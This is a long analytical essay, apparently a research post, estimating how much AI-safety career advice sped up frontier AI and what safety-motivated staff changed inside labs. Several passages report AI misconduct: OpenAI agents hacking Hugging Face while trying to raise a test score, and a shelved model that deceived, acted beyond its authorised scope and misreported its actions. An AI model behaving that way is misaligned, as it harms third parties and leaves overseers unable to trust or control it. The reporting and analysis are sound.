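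High pay is weaker evidence of a talent shortage than it looks. Salaries like those Kidd described show that companies badly want good engineers, but the formula depends on how hiring would change if pay changed. Professional footballers, for example, can be highly paid even though the number of places is fixed. If companies had to keep raising pay sharply to grow, that would be better evidence of a shortage, because it would suggest that few other qualified people were willing to join.

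The best evidence that researchers are hard to replace may be an anecdote. When Joseph's pretraining team was short of people before the launch of Claude 3 Opus, he borrowed safety researchers from elsewhere in Anthropic. He might not have needed to if equally good applicants had been available to hire, although even an excellent new hire takes time to become useful.

80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers, and 45 gave usable answers about their best candidates, according to its *Half-year update* for late 2025. Of those candidates, 20.8% had come through the 80,000 Hours job board. So these employers found most of their best candidates elsewhere, but would have had noticeably fewer to choose from if the board's users hadn't found the jobs some other way. A famous AI company probably depends on the board much less than a small nonprofit does.

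Companies growing this fast and with this much money don't seem to have a fixed number of research jobs, though the number may be closer to fixed for a particular team in a particular month. The effect of a hire probably also depends on the job. Many people can sell software, so a safety-motivated salesperson mostly displaces another salesperson. Far fewer can improve the pretraining of a very large model, so a recruit who can do that probably adds most of one person's work to the company's total. The replaceability argument is therefore weakest for the jobs that critics worry about most.

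The same reasoning applies to safety jobs. If safety teams had a fixed number of places, advice to join them would do good only by improving the quality of the people hired. But Kidd says these teams have trouble hiring, which suggests that recruits add a lot. Motivation may also affect the quality of safety work, because someone who fears a catastrophe may choose more useful projects than a replacement who just wants to work at a lab. That fear doesn't make a model any less capable if the person works on pretraining instead.

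### From 100 people to 20 extra staff

Suppose that 100 people who followed the advice now have capabilities jobs at frontier companies, and that 30 of them would not be there otherwise. If 10 of those 30 fill jobs that other people would have held, the companies employ 20 more capabilities staff than they would have without the advice. Each of the 30 then adds two thirds of a job on average.

All three inputs are illustrative. The 100 is a round number, and the two thirds is a guess at where a fast-growing industry falls between zero and one. The 30% is similar to some figures in 80,000 Hours' surveys, but those surveys covered every field it advises on and included only people who chose to respond. The true share has probably also fallen over time. In 2017 OpenAI was small and a good student might never have thought of applying, whereas anyone qualified to work there now has certainly heard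 of it.

The table shows how many extra staff there would be for every 100 such people under other assumptions.

| Share who would not otherwise be there | Fixed headcount | A third of a job each | Two thirds of a job each | A whole job each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 30% | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 60% | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

These numbers would be higher if the newcomers were more productive than the people they displaced. If each of the 30 newcomers in the main example got 10% more done, they would do the work of 33, and the net gain would be equivalent to 23 extra staff rather than 20. With fixed headcount, the same difference would be equivalent to three extra staff. How 20 extra people affect the pace of AI is a separate question, and depends a great deal on who they are.

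The example also leaves out people whom the advice kept away from capabilities work. Suppose that 15 of every 100 MATS fellows would have done capabilities work at frontier companies without the programme, and that 10 do so now. MATS would then have taken five people away from that work. If each would have added two thirds of a job, the companies would have about three fewer capabilities staff because of MATS. Kidd's claim that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway makes this more plausible, as long as a fair number of them would have joined frontier companies. Counting the alumni who now do capabilities work can't show whether this happened, because those who would have joined a pretraining team but became safety researchers instead can't be distinguished from other safety researchers.

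## How much the flow could have sped up frontier AI

Nobody seems to have measured how much sooner powerful AI will arrive if one more researcher works on it. Paul Christiano's guess that his own work brought it forward by a few days is about the closest anyone has come. In *Vim vs. VSCode*, a page of forum comments, someone asks for a much cruder number, roughly how many researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier AI for a year. Even that question has no accepted answer, so anyone estimating the effect of the advice has to build the estimate from its parts.

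### From extra staff to days

AI improves because companies find better methods and because they use more computing power and data. Extra researchers mostly affect the methods. So the estimate needs a, the share of AI progress that comes from better methods, as well as e, the research elasticity from the earlier formula. Then, roughly:

days gained per year = 365 × a × e × (extra staff ÷ all frontier research staff)

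Suppose the advice left the companies with 20 more capabilities staff than they would otherwise have had, as in the earlier example, and that they employ 2,000 researchers in all. That is 1% more researchers. If e is 0.5, research output rises by 0.5%. If a is also 0.5, AI as a whole improves 0.25% faster, a gain of about 0.9 days over a year. With 300 extra staff, the gain is about 14 days.

Producing 300 extra staff would require 1,500 people to follow the advice into capabilities jobs, at the earlier rate of 20 extra staff for every 100 people. That is three quarters of all the researchers in this example. The rough guess was that 30 to 45 of all MATS fellows so far were in capabilities work, many of them not at frontier companies. Nobody has counted the people 80,000 Hours advised, but 300 looks more like an upper limit than a likely value.

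### How much progress comes from better methods

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

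"Dominated" suggests that a is above 0.5, and other sources agree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, so a developer could reach the same performance a year later with a sixth of the computing power. Meanwhile, Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, as You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If the computing power used to train each model grew at the same rate, the two gains would multiply, so their shares come from logarithms:

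a = ln 6 ÷ (ln 6 + ln 4) ≈ 0.56

With threefold growth, *a* is about 0.62. But the companies spend a lot of that money on serving customers and running experiments, so the computing power behind each model has probably grown more slowly than spending, which would raise *a*. *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), a forecaster's list of best guesses, puts the share at perhaps 60% to 80%.

Many of the improvements come after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. It also uses computing power, so better methods don't explain the whole gain. Still, a safety-motivated person who works on reinforcement learning may speed up AI as much as someone on the pretraining team.

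The effects of better methods and more computing power are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If a company adopts the design and then buys more chips, some of the later gain looks like algorithmic progress even though no researcher had a new idea. An estimate of 0.7 for *a* may therefore overstate researchers' contribution.

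### How much another researcher adds

The research elasticity is much less certain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review ways of measuring it, using an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ × A^−β × I^λ

Here A is the quality of a technology, such as the efficiency of a program, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ gives the immediate effect of more effort on the rate of progress, so it is the same as e. The exponent β describes how much harder the next improvement becomes as the technology gets better. Economists often quote λ ÷ β, the "returns to research effort", but that ratio describes the long run, so using it in the formula for days would give the wrong answer.

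Their most detailed software data come from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have continually improved. They estimate λ at 0.39, so 10% more effort makes progress about 4% faster. But they measured effort by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day, which is a better measure of computing power than of human labor.

For computer vision and three other kinds of software, they instead counted the people who wrote research papers. Their central estimates of λ range from about 1.3 to 2.1, which would mean that 10% more researchers make progress more than 10% faster. These estimates are probably too high, because the computing power available for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, and Erdil and colleagues warn that counting researchers can miss its contribution. The estimates are also extremely uncertain, because each rests on a single figure for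 how fast the software improved. For computer vision, the 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.0.

The evidence is even weaker for the whole American economy. Productivity and the number of researchers rose together so steadily that 67 years of data gave Erdil and colleagues about as much information as three independent observations would have. They couldn't rule out a λ of zero.

Frontier companies might have a low elasticity because their researchers need chips to test ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and computing power changed with the prices of the two, and got opposite answers from two reasonable models.

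In the first model, each unit of computing power is equally useful whatever the size of the latest AI system. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that computing power and employees can easily substitute for each other. In the second model, progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest system. Those experiments became more expensive as the systems grew. On that view, researchers need experiments to make progress, so hiring more researchers without more chips adds almost nothing.

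Whitfill and Wu are cautious about both results. They had only 27 observations, their headcounts included non-research staff, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They think the data are better for the first model, but a statistical check counts against it.

AI researchers lean towards the second model. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports AI researchers' responses to a scenario of much faster research, and most of them named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint.

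Other forecasters choose something in between. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

This makes e equal to 0.55. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that if a company's staff all worked four times as fast, AI would progress 1.75 times as fast. In the formula for days, that implies a × e is about 0.4, which is consistent with e = 0.55 and a = 0.73.

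But the elasticity for extra staff is probably below 0.55, because four researchers have to hold meetings and may repeat each other's experiments, while one researcher working four times as fast avoids both problems.

### What the formula gives

There is no good count of frontier research staff. Guesses by Zvi Mowshowitz and Rob Wiblin range from hundreds of people to a few thousand, so the table uses 2,000 to 5,000.

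| Assumptions | a | e | Research staff | Gain per year from 20 extra | Gain per year from 300 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opening example | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.9 days | 14 days |
| Computing power is the main limit | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 2 hours | 1.3 days |
| Greenblatt's model | 0.7 | 0.55 | 3,000 | 0.9 days | 14 days |
| Researchers are the main limit | 0.8 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.9 days | 44 days |

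The third row matches the first only because its larger field offsets its larger a and e. Greenblatt's model seems the most reasonable guess of these, though perhaps a little high because hiring is less effective than speeding people up. The most uncertain value is e, which differs by a factor of ten between the second and last rows.

If β is above zero, the effect over ten years is less than ten times these gains, because a field that gets ahead finds the next improvements harder and loses some of its lead. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every year, and the advice permanently keeps that number 1% higher than it would otherwise have been. The field takes about five days to grow by 1%, so it reaches every size about five days early. In Erdil and colleagues' equation, its methods can then never get more than about five days ahead. The lead is smaller still if research also depends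 on computing power, which the extra staff don't provide.

### Why averages can mislead

The formula treats every researcher as average, but some contribute much more than others. The person who asked how many researchers would have to quit suggested a field of about 10,000 in which the top fifth do 80% of the work. If the same pattern holds within that top fifth, and again within the top fifth of that group, then 80 people do about half of all the work, each contributing as much as about 64 average researchers.

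If the advice sent 20 random people from this field, there would be about an 85% chance that none were in the top 80. In that case, the group would usually contribute about half of what the formula predicts. In the other 15% of cases, it would contribute several times more. A critic who cites one brilliant recruit and a defender who cites 20 ordinary ones could therefore both be describing the effects of the same advice accurately.

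A tentative estimate using the values from Greenblatt's model is that about 90% of researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of AI, if those who left were typical. If the best left first, a little under half would be enough. Both numbers are high because the remaining staff would still have all the chips.

Individual methods can also change the pace of the whole field. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits a huge gain to the Transformer, which replaced an older design in 2017 and 2018. It also describes a mistake that developers made until 2022 in how they scaled up their models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models like the one Noam Brown worked on.

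Other companies soon had reasoning models too, so they may already have been close. But bringing such a method forward even slightly could matter a lot. If a new method makes AI progress 50% faster, and one person's work makes it available a month early, the gain is about 15 days. In Greenblatt's model, it takes 300 extra average staff a whole year to gain that much. (The 50% and the month are both invented.)

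Nicholas Joseph says only tens of people were working on large language models in 2021. If he is right, two extra people among 50 would have made the field 4% larger. With the same a and e, they would have moved it ahead by more than five days in that year alone, about as much as 20 extra people among 3,000 would in six years. Some of that lead would since have faded as the field grew. Even so, the few people who followed the advice early may have had more effect than the much larger number who have followed it since.

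### Money, rivals and AI researchers

The formula also leaves out how a company's success affects everyone else. Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours consultation pointed out that capabilities work can encourage others to invest in removing the same obstacles, or to spend more on training large models. The lowest estimate of how much the release of ChatGPT sped up AI is Christiano's one week, which is still more than the speedup from 20 average researchers in a year on any row of the table.

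A small increase in funding can have an effect on this scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023 (You). Spending that grows fourfold a year grows by about 2.7% a week, so someone who helps a company raise 2.7% more money than it otherwise would could bring its supply of chips forward by a week. This supports the warnings from 80,000 Hours and Expert 1 about fundraising jobs, even though people in those jobs do no research.

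Some of the time lost to an early speedup might be regained later, though, when it would be more useful. Expert 6 thought that if companies spend more on large models now, they have less room to increase spending suddenly when AI is close to human level, so the world might have more time with systems near that level.

AI systems now do part of the research, which makes the formula harder to apply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration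 to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

If AI systems can do everything a researcher does, extra people matter less. For example, if the systems do as much research as 3,000 human staff, adding 20 people to a staff of 3,000 increases total research by 0.33% instead of 0.67%. But if the systems can do only some parts of the job, the work left to people may slow down the rest, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests. Each additional researcher could then matter more than before.

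Tadepalli disputes METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration. He argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more chips for experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. The cause of the acceleration affects how long a lead lasts. If growing computing power sets the pace, a ten-day lead from earlier years shrinks to five days when the pace doubles. If AI's own research ability sets the pace, a field that is one day ahead stays one day ahead, because it also gets its AI researchers a day early.

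Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. He thinks a simple extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. If he's right, somebody who starts a fellowship now has very little time to speed AI up or slow it down, and most of any speedup the advice caused has already happened.

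### One author among 6,000

Expert 8's argument that one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to the field now looks less convincing, because a recruit to a pretraining team joins a much smaller group. Many of the 6,000 NeurIPS authors were working on theory, medical images or other subjects that have little to do with frontier models. Expert 6 didn't think most academic machine learning brought powerful AI closer.

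With the values of a and e from Greenblatt's model, one person among 6,000 speeds AI up by about 34 minutes a year, and one among 3,000 by just over an hour. In 2021, the year of the conference, one of the 50 or so people working on large language models would have sped it up by almost three days. These figures assume an average researcher and don't account for replaceability.

A small fraction can still mean a large harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that losing a year of preparation raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Losing 34 minutes then raises it by about one in 1.5 million. With eight billion people alive, that is more than 5,000 expected deaths for each year the person works. Anyone who finds that number absurd can change the one percentage point, but pointing out that 1/6,000 is tiny doesn't refute the estimate. The same arithmetic applies to small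 contributions to safety.

The expert made a better argument in the same reply: companies' existing incentives to do capabilities work are far stronger than any push from 80,000 Hours' readers. This is a claim about replaceability, and the argument gets stronger as the industry gets richer.

### Whether safety recruits make up for it

The programmes' main defence is that they produce far more safety work than capabilities work. Kidd based the 2023 ratio of five to ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher partly on there being "more low-hanging fruit in safety". MATS later gave a figure closer to 100.

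The formula for days can be used to test these ratios. An extra safety researcher increases the amount of safety work done before powerful AI arrives, while an extra capabilities researcher shortens the time available for it. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, as in the earlier forum example, and both kinds of research have an elasticity of 0.55.

1. One more safety researcher adds 0.055% to safety research, which over a year is worth nearly five hours of the whole safety field's work.
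2. One more capabilities researcher brings powerful AI about 20 minutes closer each year, if a is 0.7, so the safety field loses 20 minutes of work.
3. The safety researcher is therefore worth about 14 capabilities researchers.

So Kidd's figure of five to ten is reasonable, and follows mostly from the relative sizes of the two fields. A figure of 100 would also require safety researchers to be about seven times as effective for some other reason, such as having easier problems or choosing them more carefully.

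But the lab recruits that critics worry about belong to the smaller group of frontier researchers. If 3,000 such researchers do all the work that matters, each one takes just over an hour a year from the safety field, and one safety researcher offsets the harm from only about four of them. With eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, the benefit is still about 34 times the harm. A defender of MATS could fairly ask critics to explain what would cancel out so wide a margin.

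A single exceptional capabilities researcher would more than cancel out eight average safety researchers. In the example where the best fifth do 80% of the work, each person in the top 80 does as much as 64 average researchers. But safety researchers presumably vary just as much, so this makes the result less predictable but not necessarily worse on average.

The more serious problem is that some safety research may not go faster with more people, because each step depends on the one before. For the alignment problems Expert 3 had in mind, the elasticity of safety research is close to zero, and another thousand researchers can't make up for a lost month. On the figures above, the benefit and the harm cancel out when the elasticity of safety research is about 0.016, compared with 0.55 for capabilities. The whole field seems unlikely to have an elasticity that low, but the few problems that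 decide the outcome could.

A speedup also gives governments less time to write laws and negotiate with each other, and gives the public less time to understand what is happening. An extra interpretability researcher does little to make up for either loss. If technical research is only a tenth of the preparation that matters, the ratio of 34 falls to about three.

Companies may also respond to better safety methods by releasing more powerful systems. One commenter in the 2026 discussion imagined companies that always use AI slightly more ambitiously than its reliability justifies, so more safety research leads to more ambitious uses. Headcounts would not show this effect, because the number of people working on safety could grow much faster than the number working on capabilities without anyone becoming safer.

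The figures also don't account for the side effects of safety research. A ratio of eight to one counts Christiano on the safety side, even though he thinks his work at OpenAI sped up AI more than most capabilities researchers' work did.

### Whether to count the founding of the labs

In the same 2026 discussion, a commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all exist, loosely speaking, because of earlier efforts to get people to work on catastrophic risks. The commenter wasn't sure whether the companies' founding should count, but thought that if it did, those efforts had probably done much more harm than good so far.

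This choice affects the estimate more than any other. If the three companies brought powerful AI forward by one year, that speedup would be about 400 times the annual gain from 20 extra staff in Greenblatt's model. Nobody knows whether one year is the right figure. Google's researchers invented the Transformer without help from OpenAI or Anthropic, so somebody would probably have built large language models eventually, but perhaps with less money and less competition.

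The capacity-building essay replied that anyone who blames these efforts for the companies must also credit them for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks. In its view, the world would be worse off without that movement and would face the same dangers "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". It also predicted that the movement would speed up AI much less in future than in the past, because so many other people now put money and effort into AI.

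Another commenter agreed that the benefits must be counted as broadly as the costs. The commenter saw value in having a group of people who have long worried about AI in public, for altruistic reasons, and whom others can ask what to do. The commenter thought this might outweigh the acceleration, but found it quite plausible that the net effect was negative.

The reply is a fair answer to the claim that these efforts have done more harm than good overall, but a weaker defence of any particular part of them. People could have written books about the danger, trained researchers and talked to governments without founding companies to build the technology they feared, so the value of that work doesn't justify the companies. The same applies to career advice. A student who joins a pretraining team adds only their own work to the total, and their choice doesn't affect the founding of DeepMind or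 the movement's early warnings.

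## What safety-motivated staff have changed inside the labs

If some recruits left less time for safety work by speeding up AI, that harm has to be weighed against what others persuaded their employers to do. Since 2023 the leading companies have adopted safety policies, cancelled a launch and delayed a training run. But companies rarely say whose arguments they accepted, and often their leaders or a government also wanted these changes, or an embarrassing incident had created pressure for them.

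### Scaling policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. If a model had them, Anthropic would need stronger security and safeguards before going further, and it promised to pause training if those weren't ready. OpenAI published a similar Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

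Much of the idea came from people who had already left a lab. ARC Evals, which later became METR, helped develop it. Beth Barnes, who ran ARC Evals, and Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation, had both worked at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders, who had also left OpenAI, were easy to persuade. So safety-motivated people did change what a lab promised, but junior staff didn't do it by winning over reluctant managers.

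Governments also helped bring about these safety policies. Britain asked the leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind released its safety framework days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives another reason companies copy each other. He says many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in that practice "almost without fail".

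If that's true, a good applicant with two offers can influence a lab without working there. It would also make the choice between labs matter more than 80,000 Hours suggested in 2023, when it left that choice to its readers. But Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way, and he has an obvious interest in people believing the theory. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but worries that applicants may cite a practice only to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors about what recruits want.

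All three companies later made their safety policies more flexible. In 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind began describing its safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole industry. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards weren't ready. Jared Kaplan told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while others carried on.

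Holden Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, publicly defended the change. Some of the people most worried about AI had concluded that it was a mistake to promise to stop even if competitors didn't, so this wasn't simply a case of commercial staff overruling safety staff. They may have been right. But the promise to pause was the most expensive part of the policy, and it lasted less than two and a half years. As far as outsiders know, it never stopped a training run. The testing and the published reports survived, and California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so companies can't easily abandon that part.

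### OpenAI's promises to its safety staff

When OpenAI set up its superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, so its safety researchers had an unusually powerful ally inside the company.

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its 2023 computing power. If OpenAI's computing power tripled each year, as its spending has, that amount would be only about 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. When Leike left, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then dissolved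 the team.

This is the clearest failure of influence from inside. The staff had persuaded OpenAI to commit publicly to a specific figure, but they still couldn't get the chips. Sutskever had by then lost much of his power after joining the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. ChatGPT's success had also given other teams a strong claim on the same chips. Outsiders can't tell which mattered more, but either way the team had no way to make OpenAI keep its promise.

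A much smaller group had more success changing OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in the spring of 2024, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. Kelsey Piper then described the agreements in Vox. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known that the company could take back people's shares. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from the terms.

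Kokotajlo's refusal mattered, but so did the journalist, the other former employees who came forward, and a public already alarmed by the resignations that month. The terms had been in place for years while safety-motivated people worked at OpenAI, and nobody inside had removed them. OpenAI also gave up little by dropping them, because the threat they contained had become an embarrassment. The superalignment team, by contrast, was asking for chips that the company could have used to make money.

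### The employees' letter and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan, it asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, and the signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

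OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed some of their work, which Nolan attributes partly to the concerns behind the letter. But the companies also had another reason to slow down, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents had recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a test. According to Axios, Altman said that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training. The letter might have achieved little without the hack.

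Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic did cite the letter when it explained its own changes, but said that some of its senior leaders had signed it too. Their signatures make it harder to treat the letter as pressure from below. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the slowdown was a good first step but that the companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent another incident. He wanted predictable limits that outsiders could verify, instead of case-by-case decisions by the companies.

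Two months later, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in October. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) says that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal had broken the story.

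OpenAI shelved a new AI model that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model was too deceptive for the company and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether a model stays within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reports what it has done.

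This is probably the best example of influence from inside. OpenAI could act on those results only because somebody had designed the tests, run them on an unreleased model and reported bad news a few weeks before a launch. Jain also had enough authority, or enough support from people with authority, for the results to matter, which the superalignment team had lacked in 2024.

OpenAI also had business reasons. Few companies want a coding agent that does things nobody asked for and then misreports what it did. After the attack on Hugging Face, another incident could have been very expensive for a company preparing to go public. A safety team probably wins more often when an unsafe model is also a bad product, so this case is weaker evidence of what would happen with a model that customers loved but that was dangerous for other reasons.

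The cancellation also had a limited effect on the pace of AI. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Cancelling a launch protects customers but doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model for its own research or from training the next one.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by January.

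Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to safety projects. This is presumably the reassignment that Zarkesh mentioned without giving a figure.

The delay is hard to credit to staff pressure because Amodei, the chief executive, argues for it himself. He had been thinking about the risks since at least 2016, but he thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about aligning dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mostly by helping to build its successors, and because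 OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Neither is an argument from an employee. Still, the essay's title matches the name of the letter that Anthropic's staff had signed in July, and Amodei links to the letter's website when he introduces his plan. Staff may well have helped him see what to do about facts that already worried him.

Politics and business may have mattered too. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes growing calls in Washington for restrictions on AI, and a company that slows down voluntarily is in a better position to shape the law. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, and its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster, though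 shares move for many reasons.

One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) questioned whether the pause delayed anything, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody would blow the whistle.

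The reply describes a kind of influence that 80,000 Hours' readers seldom hear about. A company with many worried employees can't easily fake a pause, so its promises are more believable, even if none of those employees ever has to speak out. This works only if enough of them know what the company is training and feel free to talk about it. OpenAI's old exit agreements would have made employees much less likely to feel free to talk.

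The six-week delay itself seems to postpone dangerous capabilities very little. Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimates a median postponement of two to three days in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic continues its research during the delay, so it has better methods ready when the training run starts.

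Amodei also announced, as an experiment, that whenever a model advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. He suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence (ASI). The table combines its results with Lifland's.

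| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining one model six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
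| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland's figures for the waiting periods also assume that the waits remain in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 14-day wait would add about a tenth of a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and an agreement with China.

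A delay of two or three days seems more significant when compared with the harm that critics attribute to career advice. In Greenblatt's model, 20 extra capabilities staff bring AI forward by 0.9 days a year, so this one delay offsets about three years of their work.

Moving 100 people from capabilities to safety work could matter more. Under the same assumptions, a capabilities field of 3,000 researchers that loses 100 for a year falls behind by about 4.7 days. The earlier rough estimate was that every 100 people who follow the advice into capabilities jobs add 20 extra staff, so the move would cancel the effect of 500 such people. It would also make a safety field of 1,000 researchers 10% larger. But Anthropic can hire replacements, which would make the gain much smaller.

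Whether any of this counts as a benefit of the advice depends on whether Amodei and his co-founders count as safety-motivated staff who changed a lab. If they do, they get credit for the delay, but they are also responsible for everything Anthropic has done to speed up the race. Amodei says that his strategy works better when Anthropic leads, and that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into it in ways outsiders can't see.

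### Benton and Coxon leave Anthropic

Benton left Anthropic for METR in late August 2026. Coxon resigned on 8 September, and Benton published an explanation three days later because of what Coxon had written.

Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Nolan, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well and raced anyway. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that he resigned two months before his stock options would have vested, which made it difficult to accuse him of protecting the company's share price.

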